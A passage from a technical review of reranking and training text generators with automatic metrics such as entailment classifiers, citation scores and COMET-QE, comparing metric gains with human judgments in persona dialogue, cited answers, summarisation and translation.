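| Contradicting replies, calibrated | 25% ± 8 | 16% ± 6 |

After calibration, the overall score rose by 8%, while the share of consistent replies rose by 30% and the share of contradicting replies fell by 36%. Relative to the uncertainty, the overall gain is about two thirds of a standard deviation and the other two changes are about one or slightly more, so none of the three is firm. With 100 conversations on each side, chance alone would produce a raw difference in overall score as large as 0.23 about one time in six.

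The overall score measures how well the program played its character rather than whether people preferred its replies, so a dull conversation that stuck to the persona could earn a 5.

The gains were smaller than in the automatic test partly because workers marked about half of all replies as neither consistent nor contradicting, and the penalty has little effect on such replies. The penalty also checked replies only against the persona, while the workers counted contradictions of earlier remarks too. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a check against earlier remarks, in which a language model lists the speaker's previous lines that clearly conflict with the new one.

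Kim and colleagues did measure how engaging replies were, but for their own method, which doesn't need an entailment classifier. It raises the probability of words that would help an imagined listener tell the right persona from two others. Three judges rated each of 250 replies. Consistency, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.53 to 0.61. Engagingness, on a four-point scale, rose from 2.48 to 2.55, a difference that could be due to chance. When the method is applied too strongly, the text becomes incoherent. Given a persona who builds houses and loves cats, the model wrote that "construction workers earn 5 cats so building houses affords us special pets".

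### Training on the same signal

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, used Dialogue NLI to train a generator instead of reranking its output. The reward for a reply was:

$$0.4\,N + 0.6\,\big(\max_i E_i - \max_j C_j\big)$$

A second classifier estimates $N$, the probability that a person wrote the reply. $E_i$ and $C_j$ are the probabilities of entailment and contradiction for each persona sentence. Unlike the 2018 penalty, this reward is higher for a reply that mentions the persona than for a neutral one.

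Five judges rated 100 replies from each system. A reply got 0 if it contradicted the persona, was irrelevant or was ungrammatical, 1 if it answered without being informative, and 2 if it was relevant and informative. The best version averaged 1.20, compared with 1.12 for the strongest competing system, a Transformer. This difference could be due to chance, because the five ratings of each reply are not independent.

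REGS is a closer comparison because it also trains against a classifier that tells human replies from machine ones, but has no entailment reward. It averaged 1.08, and 24% of its scores were zeros, compared with 18% for the new system, a difference of six points. A separate entailment classifier found contradictions in 10.8% of REGS's replies and 5.6% of the new system's, a difference of about five points. Since a contradiction scores 0 by definition, much of the improvement in quality scores may just reflect the drop in contradictions.

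When Song and colleagues used the entailment reward without the human-or-machine classifier, contradictions fell from 12.1% to 7.2%, but the text became less fluent by an automatic measure and its variety of word pairs fell by more than a third. They report no human ratings for that version.

### Resampling replies that pass on a source

A program that passes on facts from a source needs a stricter check, as a summariser does, because the source may neither entail nor contradict an invented fact. The usual test dataset is Wizard of Wikipedia, in which one crowdworker, the "wizard", could consult Wikipedia while chatting and marked the text each reply was based on.

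Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) tried actual resampling on this dataset in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*. Their program drew replies from T5, a pretrained language model, until one passed three tests or ten draws had failed. The reply had to avoid first-person pronouns such as "I", take most of its words from the marked evidence, and be entailed by that evidence according to a classifier trained on MultiNLI. They also tried control codes, labels in the model's input that mark during training whether a reply is entailed, so that a developer can later request an entailed one. For each version, three raters scored each of 100 replies from 1 to 5.

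| Version | Relevance | Faithfulness | Objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 alone | 4.84 | 3.66 | 2.82 |
| Resampling | 4.77 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| Control codes | 4.66 | 4.64 | 4.53 |
| Both | 4.82 | 4.42 | 4.30 |

Resampling raised faithfulness by half a point, with no significant loss of relevance. Control codes raised it by a whole point, but relevance fell significantly. Resampling may have raised faithfulness less because the untrained generator often produced no suitable reply. On the test set, a quarter of the resampled replies still failed the entailment check.

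One of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, from a GPT-2 model with control codes, shows the loss of relevance. A speaker says that even riding a bike is hard with their poor balance. The controlled model's reply, taken almost word for word from the evidence, is that people have also used unicycles for something like mountain biking. The ordinary model's reply is "yeah i understand that", which the evidence does not entail.

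### Attribution against specificity

Chawla and colleagues quantify this conflict with two scores. Their attribution score is the log-probability that the evidence entails the reply, according to a classifier trained on MultiNLI. Their specificity score is the log-probability that DialoGPT, a separate dialogue model, assigns to the reply as the next turn, so it measures how well the reply fits the conversation rather than how precise its wording is.

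Either score is easy to maximise alone. Copying the evidence verbatim gives the highest attribution, and taking DialoGPT's own most likely reply, ignoring the evidence, gives the highest specificity. Chawla and colleagues rescaled both scores so that the copied evidence gets 1 for attribution and 0 for specificity, and DialoGPT's reply gets the reverse. They also found that hiding some of the conversation from a T5 model raised attribution and lowered specificity, while hiding some of the evidence had the opposite effect.

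To reward a balance, they combined the scores in a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low:

$$H = \frac{2AS}{A + S}$$

Both extremes score 0 by this measure. But the wizards' replies, which people wrote, score only 0.23, lower than those of every trained system in the comparison (0.27 to 0.49). A developer who selected replies by this score would favor replies less like the ones people wrote.

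### Editing plans to raise both scores

PLEDGE, the system that Chawla and colleagues built, tries to raise both scores in three steps:

1. A T5 model writes a plan for the reply. The plan is a list of keywords, a list of features (such as "question", "objective" or "entailed"), or both.
2. An editor replaces parts of the plan. It learned from the plans behind the best-scoring and worst-scoring 30% of training replies, and makes changes that are typical of the first group and untypical of the second.
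3. The T5 model writes the reply from the edited plan.

The editor can repeat step 2, and most of the gain on automatic metrics came within six rounds. For the human evaluation, three annotators judged each of 100 examples. They rated specificity from 1 to 5, which Chawla and colleagues rescaled to 0 to 1, and answered yes or no on attribution. The table compares results after no edits with results after nine.

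| Plan | Automatic attribution | Automatic specificity | Automatic *H* | Human attribution | Human specificity | Human *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.595 → 0.660 | 0.368 → 0.376 | 0.455 → 0.479 | 0.873 → 0.867 | 0.777 → 0.762 | 0.822 → 0.811 |
| Features | 0.543 → 0.802 | 0.409 → 0.353 | 0.466 → 0.490 | 0.830 → 0.870 | 0.748 → 0.719 | 0.787 → 0.787 |
| Both | 0.520 → 0.648 | 0.406 → 0.382 | 0.456 → 0.481 | 0.837 → 0.813 | 0.752 → 0.742 | 0.792 → 0.776 |

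Editing raised the automatic *H* for all three kinds of plan, mostly by improving attribution. When humans judged the replies, *H* fell for two kinds and stayed level for the third. The falls are small relative to the standard errors, about 0.02 for each human score, so the evidence that editing did harm is weak, but these figures show no sign that it helped. Unedited keyword plans had the best human result, 0.82, which only matched plain T5.

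Chawla and colleagues noticed that edited replies tended to be shorter and blander, and suspect that this came from DialoGPT's tendency to produce short, generic phrases. In one example, a user asks whether iguanas have teeth and whether their bite hurts, but the evidence covers only their length. The reply from the original plan expresses uncertainty and then gives the fact about length. The edited reply, "yes, they can range in length, including their tail," stays closer to the evidence but begins with "yes" to a question the evidence does not answer.

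Annotators judged attribution only for claims about the outside world and excused remarks like "I don't know", but the classifier scored the whole reply. Deleting "I'm not sure" can therefore raise the classifier's score without making any claim better supported.

PLEDGE edits a plan and writes one reply from it, so it does not test resampling or reranking. The scores would work the same way in either, and a reranker using them would also tend to pick short replies close to the source's wording.

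Selecting replies by a combined score may even work better than editing them. *PICK* (Wilie, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reranked ten candidates by word overlap with the source plus a measure of dialogue quality, and human raters found the chosen replies more faithful and more relevant. *PICK* used no entailment classifier, and neither score influenced how the generator wrote the candidates.

### Avoiding contradiction and requiring entailment

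When Song and colleagues ran an entailment classifier on the human replies in Persona-Chat's test set, it labelled 48% as entailing a persona sentence and about 1% as contradicting one. A filter that required entailment would discard more than half of these replies, while a filter against contradiction would discard very few. In Wizard of Wikipedia, Rashkin and colleagues' classifier labelled only 23% of the training replies as entailed by the evidence, although the wizards were supposed to draw on it.

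The rest are greetings, questions, sympathy, opinions and personal stories. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one speaker mentions being a recovering alcoholic, and the other speaker's persona has worked at the same company for 15 years. The ordinary model generates an expression of sympathy followed by a claim to be a retired athlete, which contradicts the persona. The model tuned for consistency generates "i work in a company and i'm a workaholic." The human reply congratulates the speaker on trying to recover. It is neutral towards the persona and clearly the best of the three. As with story continuations, neutral is often the preferable label.

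A sensible check would require entailment only for factual claims and accept the rest of the reply unless it contradicts something. PLEDGE's annotators judged attribution in roughly this way.

Modern language models usually mention a persona without being pushed to. *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (Shin, Lee and Lim, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4.1, on remarks unrelated to the persona. It used a common consistency score that adds one point for each persona sentence a reply entails and subtracts one for each it contradicts. The replies averaged 0.11 with no persona in the prompt and 0.92 with the full persona. A measure of irrelevant or excessive persona use also rose, from 0.60 to 0.90, though this measure is crude, since it was already 0.60 when there was no persona to overuse. The replies with the best consistency score therefore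 also overused the persona most.

*EVAL4SIM* (Bao, Perez and colleagues, 2026) uses human conversation as the target. It applies a Dialogue NLI classifier to simulated and human dialogues and lowers the score when the simulated result is either above or below the human one. Two of the ten simulated collections tested came from a system in which a critic selected dialogues for quality and faithfulness to the persona, and they ranked eighth and tenth on naturalness. The selection may not explain the low ranks, because the system's generator was older than most of its competitors. Bao and colleagues did not collect reader ratings.

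Consistency and relevance can improve together. In *Score Before You Speak*, Saggar, Darling and colleagues (2025) trained models on replies with altered nouns, each labelled with its similarity to the original, and then asked the models for replies with the top score. On three-point scales, four evaluators rated persona consistency at 2.86, against 2.58 for ordinary training, and coherence with the conversation at 2.61, against 2.35. However, the consistency scale gives 3 to a reply that reflects the persona and 2 to a neutral one, so the human ratings, like the automatic score, favour replies that reflect the persona over neutral ones.

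Overall ratings are rarer. Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, collected some for LAPDOG, a system that enriches a persona with retrieved stories and is trained for word overlap with human replies. Two annotators rated replies in 20 conversations from 1 to 5. LAPDOG's replies averaged 2.45, those from the same model without stories 2.83, and the original human replies 3.85. Only the human replies' lead was statistically significant. In one conversation, after talk of electrical work and a family farm, LAPDOG produced the sentence "I'm a recluse and I build robots." Both facts are in its persona, so neither a contradiction check nor an entailment check would have rejected the sentence.

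## Choosing cited answers by whether the sources support them

Requiring entailment makes more sense for answers with citations than for chat, because nearly every sentence in such an answer makes a factual claim and cites a passage to support it. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) used an entailment classifier to choose among drafts of these answers. They asked people whether the cited passages supported each answer and, separately, whether the answer was useful. Support improved, but usefulness did not measurably change. Few experiments have measured both outcomes on text selected by entailment.

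### Citation recall and citation precision

In Gao and colleagues' ALCE benchmark, a language model receives a question and a few retrieved 100-word passages, then writes an answer that cites the passages by number. The benchmark has three datasets of 1,000 questions. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions with several right answers, such as when the US broke away from England (it declared independence in 1776 and signed a peace treaty in 1783). ELI5 contains "how" and "why" questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". QAMPARI contains questions whose answers are lists, such as the films in which an actor appears.

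An entailment classifier called TRUE, with 11 billion parameters, checks the citations. It returns only yes or no, so neutral and contradicted statements both fail. ALCE computes two scores from its verdicts, treating each sentence of an ASQA or ELI5 answer as one statement:

- **Citation recall** is 1 for a statement if its cited passages, joined together, entail it, and 0 if they don't or if it cites nothing. The answer's score is the average over its statements.
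- **Citation precision** is 1 for a citation if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone does not entail the statement and the other cited passages still do without it. The answer's score is the average over its citations.

Here is an invented answer about the library on Harbour Street:

| Statement | What the cited passages contain | Recall | Precision of each citation |
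|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted to close the library (1). | 1 reports the vote. | 1 | 1 |
| It opened in 1931 and lends 40,000 books a year (2, 3, 4). | 2 gives the opening year, 3 the number of loans, and 4 describes another library. | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Closing it will save money (1). | 1 gives no reason for the vote. | 0 | 0 |

Two of the three statements pass, so citation recall is 0.67. Three of the five citations pass, so citation precision is 0.60.

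The precision rule can wrongly count citations as irrelevant when two passages support the same part of a statement. Suppose passage 4 also gave the opening year. Neither 2 nor 4 entails the whole second statement, and the statement is still supported if either one is removed, so the rule counts both as irrelevant. Precision would fall to 0.40 even though the citations had improved. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. Fixing it would require a classifier that recognises partial support, but they found none that could, and prompting ChatGPT to do it worked poorly.

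Citation recall and precision don't measure whether an answer is right or complete. Gao and colleagues tested answers that consisted of the first two sentences of the top retrieved passage, with a citation to that passage. Both scores reached 98.7%, but the answers contained only 18.9% of the correct short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT.

ALCE measures correctness separately. For ASQA, it is the share of known short answers that appear word for word in the output. For ELI5, a language model extracts three claims from a human-written answer, and TRUE checks how many of them the output entails. MAUVE, a measure of how closely the output resembles human writing, is a rough check on fluency.

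### Keeping the best of four drafts

In the reranking experiment, ChatGPT (the March 2023 version) wrote four answers to each question from the same five passages, and the program kept the one with the highest citation recall. The table compares the results with single answers.

| Measure | ASQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 73.6% → 84.8% | 51.1% → 69.3% |
| Citation precision | 72.5% → 81.6% | 50.0% → 67.8% |
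| Correctness | 40.4% → 40.2% | 12.0% → 11.4% |
| Fluency (MAUVE) | 66.6 → 77.0 | 57.2 → 56.1 |
| Length in words | 40.0 → 40.8 | 91.5 → 103.4 |

Correctness fell slightly in both cases, but by no more than it varies between repeated runs. The rise in fluency on ASQA is probably not meaningful, because Gao and colleagues found MAUVE sensitive to length and style and used it only to catch badly written output. The reranked answers were no shorter, so the classifier was not simply choosing drafts that said less, unlike the summariser trained by Roit and colleagues, which had learned to say less.

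Weaker models gained at least as much. On ASQA, citation recall rose from 51.1% to 71.9% for the open model Vicuna-13B and from 36.2% to 66.7% for Oasst-33B, again with little change in correctness. ChatGPT with reranking also scored well above a single answer from GPT-4, which reached at most 73.0% on ASQA. On QAMPARI, reranking raised ChatGPT's citation recall only from 20.5% to 21.2%.

Because TRUE gives only yes or no, a 40-word answer with two or three sentences has only three or four possible scores. Ties among the four drafts must have been common on ASQA, and the classifier can't break them. A probability for each statement would give a finer ranking, though some of the extra detail would be noise.

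### Better support, same usefulness

For the human evaluation, Gao and colleagues drew 100 questions each from ASQA and ELI5, and paid workers to judge answers from ChatGPT, ChatGPT with reranking, and Vicuna-13B. Workers first saw only the question and answer, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the answer was "a helpful and informative answer to the query". To judge citation recall, they saw each statement with all its cited passages and decided whether the passages fully supported it. To judge citation precision, they saw a statement with one cited passage at a time and chose full, partial or no support. A citation counted as precise if it gave at least partial support and all the statement's citations together fully supported it.

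| Dataset | System | Recall, people | Recall, classifier | Precision, people | Precision, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | ChatGPT | 74.7% | 75.3% | 76.6% | 74.4% |
| ASQA | ChatGPT, reranked | 79.3% | 83.9% | 81.9% | 80.8% |
| ASQA | Vicuna-13B | 51.6% | 50.3% | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| ELI5 | ChatGPT | 50.8% | 52.8% | 52.4% | 50.4% |
| ELI5 | ChatGPT, reranked | 59.7% | 63.0% | 60.6% | 60.6% |
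| ELI5 | Vicuna-13B | 13.4% | 13.6% | 19.2% | 18.1% |

Reranking raised citation recall, as judged by the workers, by 4.6 points on ASQA and 8.9 on ELI5. With 100 answers per system, the standard error of these differences is around five points, so the ASQA gain could easily be chance and the evidence for the ELI5 gain is only moderate. Precision rose by similar amounts on both datasets, which adds a little evidence that the gains are real, although precision depends partly on recall.

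Average usefulness ranged from 3.7 to 3.9 across the three systems on ASQA and from 3.5 to 3.6 on ELI5, with no significant differences. Gao and colleagues report only these ranges, so reranking could have raised or lowered the average by up to about 0.2 on ASQA and 0.1 on ELI5. An experiment of this size could easily miss a true difference of 0.2.

On ELI5, people found that the cited passages supported 59.7% of the statements in the reranked ChatGPT answers and 13.4% of those in Vicuna's answers, yet average usefulness ratings differed by no more than about 0.1. If a 46-point gap has so little effect, the nine-point gain from reranking should have almost none. The workers rated usefulness without seeing the passages, and Gao and colleagues observed that nearly all the answers were fluent and on topic. Without the passages, readers can't tell whether a statement is supported unless they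 already know the subject.

The classifier agreed with people's judgments of whether the sources supported an answer, and Gao and colleagues conclude from this that a better ALCE citation score "translates to improvement on human preferences". Their data don't support that conclusion, because the only rating of the answer as a whole stayed about the same. But that rating didn't compare answers in pairs, so readers who saw two drafts side by side might still have preferred the better-supported one.

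### Agreement with annotators

TRUE agreed with human judgments on 85.1% of statements for citation recall and 77.6% of citations for citation precision, with Cohen's kappa of 0.698 and 0.525 respectively. It was right 84.2% of the time when it flagged a statement as insufficiently supported, but only 66.1% of the time when it flagged a citation as irrelevant. Gao and colleagues attribute many of the false alarms about irrelevant citations to sources that only partly support a statement. A reranker that uses recall avoids most of these false alarms, whereas one that uses precision would penalise answers that combine overlapping sources.

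*WebCiteS* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) handles partial support by splitting sentences, as the summary checker InFusE does. Its dataset contains about 7,000 Chinese summaries of web search results, in which trained annotators marked every source for each sentence. Its checker counts a document as a source if the document entails at least one part of a sentence and does not contradict the whole sentence. Splitting raised the share of the annotators' citations that the checker found from 74.5% to 82.3%, while the share of the checker's own citations that were correct stayed at 77.7%. In a version that also skipped sentences needing no citation, such as introductions, the checker's agreement with the annotators was a kappa of 0.648, close to ALCE's figure for recall, though the task was different.

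The same study distinguishes sentences that none of the supplied documents support from sentences that cite the wrong document. Citation recall counts both as failures. According to the automatic checker, the cited documents fully supported 75.1% of ChatGPT's sentences, but this rose to 84.7% when the checker picked the citations itself. So nearly two fifths of the failing sentences needed only a different citation. For GPT-4, the figures were 75.7% and 81.1%. Reranking by citation recall can therefore discard a good answer because of citation errors that a developer could fix without changing the text.

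### Replacing the citation instead of the answer

*MedCite* (2025) describes a method for repairing citations in medical answers. It searches again for each statement, then reranks the retrieved documents with either an entailment classifier or a language model. The two rerankers had similar citation recall (65.4% for the classifier), but the classifier's precision was 5.8 points lower, at 55.1%. The classifier takes much less compute to run, which may justify using it.

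*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compares methods for finding the passage behind an answer, using 1,375 questions about scientific papers. BM25, a standard word-matching method, ranked the right passage first in 69% of cases. A verifier trained to judge support did so in 58%, and language models ranged from 51% to 76%. The paper's system therefore uses BM25 to propose a passage and moves the citation there only if the verifier accepts it.

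Word matching is good at finding the relevant passage but doesn't show whether the passage supports or refutes the claim. The verifier gave supported claims a higher average probability (0.83) than refuted ones (0.50), but the second average suggests that a threshold near 0.50 would accept many refuted claims.

### Selecting and scoring with the same classifier

A reranker sometimes keeps an answer because the classifier wrongly classified one of its statements as supported. If the same classifier then scores the result, it repeats the error, which counts as an improvement. ALCE's human evaluation roughly indicates the size of this effect. For the four sets of answers produced without reranking, the classifier's citation recall was within two points of people's judgments. For the reranked answers, it was too high by 4.6 points on ASQA and 3.3 on ELI5. On the same 100 ASQA questions, reranking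 raised citation recall by 8.6 points as measured by the classifier, but by 4.6 as judged by people.

Gao and colleagues expected this bias and gave it as a reason for asking people. Some later work has skipped that step. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, describe a system that works in three stages:

1. A language model drafts a cited answer from five passages, and TRUE discards every statement that its cited passages do not entail.
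2. The model answers the question again from each useful passage separately, and TRUE discards statements that the passage does not entail.
3. The model combines the surviving statements into a final answer and reuses their citations.

Qian and colleagues then score the answers with ALCE's citation metrics, which also rely on TRUE, and report no human evaluation. On ASQA with Llama 3 8B, removing both checks lowered citation F1 (which combines recall and precision) from 77.7 to 68.9, while correctness stayed at 41.6%. On ELI5, *VeriCite*'s citation F1 was 8 to 21 points higher than ordinary prompting's across five models, but its correctness was 1.4 to 2.2 points lower, from a base of 11% to 16%. Qian and colleagues did not test removing the checks on ELI5, so the lower correctness could come from discarded statements or from the rewriting.

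One of their side experiments suggests that circularity explains only a small part of the gain. On 200 ASQA questions, they replaced TRUE with DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, for the checks but kept the standard citation metrics. Citation F1 was 79.2 with DeepSeek-R1 and 80.1 with TRUE, and correctness was nearly equal. If the gain had come mainly from using TRUE for both the checks and the metrics, switching checkers should have removed most of it. But DeepSeek-R1 may be more accurate at checking, which could hide some of the bias, and the two checkers may make some of the same errors. Citation F1 was only 73.0 when Llama 3 8B checked its own statements.

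The same circularity can enter through training data. Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Retrieval Augmented Language Model with Self-Reasoning*, had GPT-4 write 10,000 training examples. They kept the 2,000 that gave correct answers and passed thresholds on ALCE's citation scores, then evaluated the trained models with those same scores. Their 13-billion-parameter model had a citation recall of 72.3% on ASQA, above GPT-4's 68.5%, but its answers were less correct (35.2% against 41.3%). Part of the lead in citation recall may come from wording that suits the classifier. Measuring how much would require human judgments or an independent checker.

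Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, give entailment a more limited role, as a filter. To build training data, they sample several cited answers per question and regenerate any that are wrong or not entailed by their citations. From the rest, they keep the answer whose references score highest for being convincing and concise. Ranking by these qualities, which are closer to what readers notice, seems sensible given ALCE's flat usefulness scores. However, the ratings come from a language model and are also among the measures in the final evaluation.

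### What readers respond to

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from people who asked their own questions and compared answers from two anonymous models with web search. They fitted a model that predicts the vote from differences between the two answers, and found that people tended to choose the answer with more citations (a coefficient of 0.21) and the longer answer (0.33).

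For about 800 conversations, a language model also labelled whether each cited page supported the claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. Answers with more supporting citations tended to get more votes (coefficient 0.29), but so did answers with more irrelevant ones (0.27). Between two otherwise equal answers, a one-unit lead in either measure would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

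These are correlations, and an answer with many citations may be better in other ways. Still, if support strongly influenced votes, the first two coefficients should differ much more. The irrelevant citations often came close to supporting the claim, for example when the page covered a related subject or the claim went slightly beyond what the page said. A user would have to read the page to notice.

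Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran a randomised experiment and recorded how often people looked at the citations. Each of 303 participants asked ten questions and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations depending on the group, and the links were either search results for that answer or random links from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

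Participants hovered over a citation, which revealed its address, for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. They trusted the answers they checked less than the ones they didn't. Where they had checked a random citation, trust averaged 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Participants chose when to check, so they may have checked because they already had doubts. The experiment also varied only the citations' relevance, and nobody verified that the "valid" links supported the answers, so it can't show how readers respond to a relevant source that fails to back the claim.

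Experts who can consult the sources seem to be more demanding. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed researchers' choices between cited answers to scientific questions, with 12,249 choices from one dataset and 169 from another. They controlled for the length and content of the answers. In the larger dataset, a one-standard-deviation increase in the diversity of sources was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance of being chosen, and the same increase in the number of citations with a 3.5-point lower chance.

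The second figure conflicts less with Miroyan and colleagues' result than it seems to, because Hou and colleagues' measure of diversity rises with the number of different sources. With diversity held fixed, a higher citation count mostly means citing the same sources again.

Some citation numbers in the smaller dataset have no entry in the reference list, and some entries are never cited in the text. Readers can see these mismatches without opening a source. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatches lowered the chance of winning by 10.1 points, which shows that experts penalise careless citation. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the sources supported the claims, so their results do not show whether experts reward support.

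Four language models used in place of human judges, without access to the sources, showed no comparable penalty for mismatches. They did prefer answers less when Hou and colleagues put wrong years in the reference list or scrambled the titles. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title linked to the wrong source, lowered their preference by only two to four points.

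## Summaries and translations chosen by other automatic metrics

Gao and colleagues' reranked answers had better citations, but people found them no more useful. Something similar happens when developers select text with metrics unrelated to entailment, such as counts of shared words or models trained on human ratings of translations. Selecting by a single metric has often raised that metric without improving human ratings, and in one careful translation study it lowered human ratings. Results are better where researchers combined several metrics or fitted the metric to people's choices.

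### Summaries ranked by consistency and relevance

Pernes, Mendes and Martins (2022), in *Improving abstractive summarization with energy-based re-ranking*, selected news summaries with two existing scores known as CTC. Both use an alignment model, which estimates for each token of one text how likely it is that another text contains the same information. For an article $x$, a human-written reference summary $y$ and a candidate summary $\hat{y}$, the scores are:

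$$\text{consistency} = \text{mean}\big(\text{align}(\hat{y} \to x)\big)$$

$$\text{relevance} = \text{mean}\big(\text{align}(\hat{y} \to x)\big) \times \text{mean}\big(\text{align}(y \to \hat{y})\big)$$

A candidate is consistent if the article backs its words, and relevant if it also covers what the reference summary contains. Nobody has a reference summary for a new article, so Pernes and colleagues trained a BERT model to predict how the two scores together would rank a list of candidates, using only the article and the candidates. The model gives each candidate a number $E$, which should be low for good ones. With the $k$ candidates sorted from best to worst, training raises the probability of that order:

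$$P(\text{order}) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\exp(-E_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=i}^{k}\exp(-E_j/\tau)}$$

The first factor is the probability of picking the best candidate from the whole list, the second is the probability of picking the next best from what remains, and so on. The constant $\tau$ controls how much a given difference in $E$ matters.

BART, a pretrained model fine-tuned to write summaries, produced eight candidates per article, and the ranker chose one. On XSum, the automatic consistency score rose from 83.2 to 86.0 and the relevance score from 52.2 to 54.7. On the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, consistency rose from 95.0 to 96.2 and relevance from 61.8 to 63.3.

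Pernes and colleagues then asked two linguists to compare pairs of summaries for 30 articles from each dataset. The linguists did not know which system had written each summary. The comparison also included CLIFF, another summariser, which was trained to distinguish consistent summaries from inconsistent ones. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the linguists judged the reranked summary better, equal or worse.

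| Compared with | Criterion | CNN and *Daily Mail* | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART without reranking | Factual consistency | 13% / 80% / 7% | 15% / 72% / 13% |
| BART without reranking | Relevance | 30% / 52% / 18% | 12% / 77% / 12% |
| BART without reranking | Fluency | 24% / 58% / 18% | 30% / 63% / 7% |
| CLIFF | Factual consistency | 12% / 68% / 20% | 10% / 63% / 27% |
| CLIFF | Relevance | 45% / 20% / 35% | 8% / 63% / 28% |
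| CLIFF | Fluency | 32% / 42% / 27% | 7% / 88% / 8% |

On XSum, the dataset where the consistency score rose most, the linguists saw practically no change in consistency or relevance. Fluency improved there, at 18 against 4, and this is the only clear gain over plain BART, but neither score measures fluency. On CNN and *Daily Mail* all three criteria improved, but each figure comes from only 60 judgments, so the gain in consistency is eight judgments against four.

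The comparison with CLIFF is stronger evidence against the metric. For the 30 XSum articles, the reranked summary scored higher on consistency in 22 cases and on relevance in 20, yet the linguists favoured CLIFF on both. Over the whole XSum test set, CLIFF's consistency score was slightly below plain BART's (82.6 against 83.2), but the linguists judged CLIFF more consistent in 25% of comparisons and BART in 12%.

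In three XSum cases, both linguists judged CLIFF's summary more consistent than the reranked one. Pernes and colleagues found obviously invented information in all three reranked summaries and none in CLIFF's. The metric had scored the reranked summary higher in two of the three cases.

The linguists' judgments of consistency are also not very reliable. They agreed on only 50% of the CNN and *Daily Mail* comparisons and 56% of the XSum ones, about what chance would give when most judgments are ties. The study is therefore better evidence that the metric was unreliable on XSum than that reranking didn't help there.

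### A single quality estimate in translation

Translation research has stronger metrics to select with because researchers have trained models on large numbers of human ratings of machine translations. One of these models, COMET, predicts how people would rate a translation, given the source sentence and a human reference translation. COMET-QE makes the same prediction without the reference, so developers can use it on new text.

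Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, compared ordinary beam search with four ways of choosing among many candidates. The simplest picks the candidate with the highest COMET-QE score. The next uses a weighted sum:

$$s(y) = \sum_k w_k f_k(y)$$

The terms $f_k$ are the translation model's log-probability and four quality estimates that need no reference translation, including COMET-QE. Fernandes and colleagues tuned the weights $w_k$ to maximize the chosen candidates' COMET scores on validation sentences that had human translations.

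Another method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, compares each candidate with all the others, treating each of those as if it were a correct translation, and keeps the candidate with the best average score. A mistake that appears in one draft and not in the rest lowers that draft's average. In symbols, with $M$ other drafts $y_j$ and a similarity score $u$, here COMET, the choice is:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} u(y_j, y)$$

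This gets expensive, since 50 candidates need about 2,500 comparisons. The last method therefore shortens the list with the weighted sum first.

Professional translators rated 300 sentences per test set from 1 (no overlap in meaning) to 5 (the same meaning, naturally expressed). Large models that had won a 2019 competition translated two of the test sets, and small models trained on about 200,000 examples translated two others. Each cell gives the COMET score and then the human rating. An asterisk marks a rating significantly better than beam search at the 5% level.

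| Selection | English–German, large | English–Russian, large | English–German, small | English–French, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.580 / 4.28 | 0.536 / 3.62 | 0.303 / 3.68 | 0.481 / 3.92 |
| COMET-QE alone | 0.601 / 4.19 | 0.621 / 3.25 | 0.407 / 3.67 | 0.555 / 3.63 |
| Weighted sum | 0.628 / 4.33 | 0.644 / 3.65 | 0.472 / 3.90* | 0.639 / 4.05* |
| Minimum Bayes risk | 0.636 / 4.27 | 0.624 / 3.66 | 0.448 / 3.79* | 0.613 / 4.05* |
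| Weighted sum, then minimum Bayes risk | 0.642 / 4.30 | 0.674 / 3.72* | 0.501 / 3.83* | 0.661 / 4.09* |
| Human translation | – / 4.51 | – / 4.07 | – / 4.38 | – / 4.00 |

Choosing translations by COMET-QE alone raised the COMET score on all four test sets but did not raise the human rating on any of them. The human rating fell by 0.37 points for Russian and 0.29 for French, which are large drops on a five-point scale. For Russian, COMET-QE alone and minimum Bayes risk decoding had almost the same COMET score (0.621 and 0.624), but their human ratings were 3.25 and 3.66.

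In a second study with the two large models, experts marked each error as minor, major or critical. Critical errors in the Russian translations rose from 49 with beam search to 80 with COMET-QE alone. On a score out of 100 that subtracts more for worse errors, the Russian translations got 79.8 with beam search, 76.3 with COMET-QE alone, 86.0 with the weighted sum and 86.8 with the two-stage method. No method clearly beat beam search for German, where the translations were already close to the human ones. Beam search scored 95.7, the weighted sum 96.2 and minimum Bayes risk decoding 94.4.

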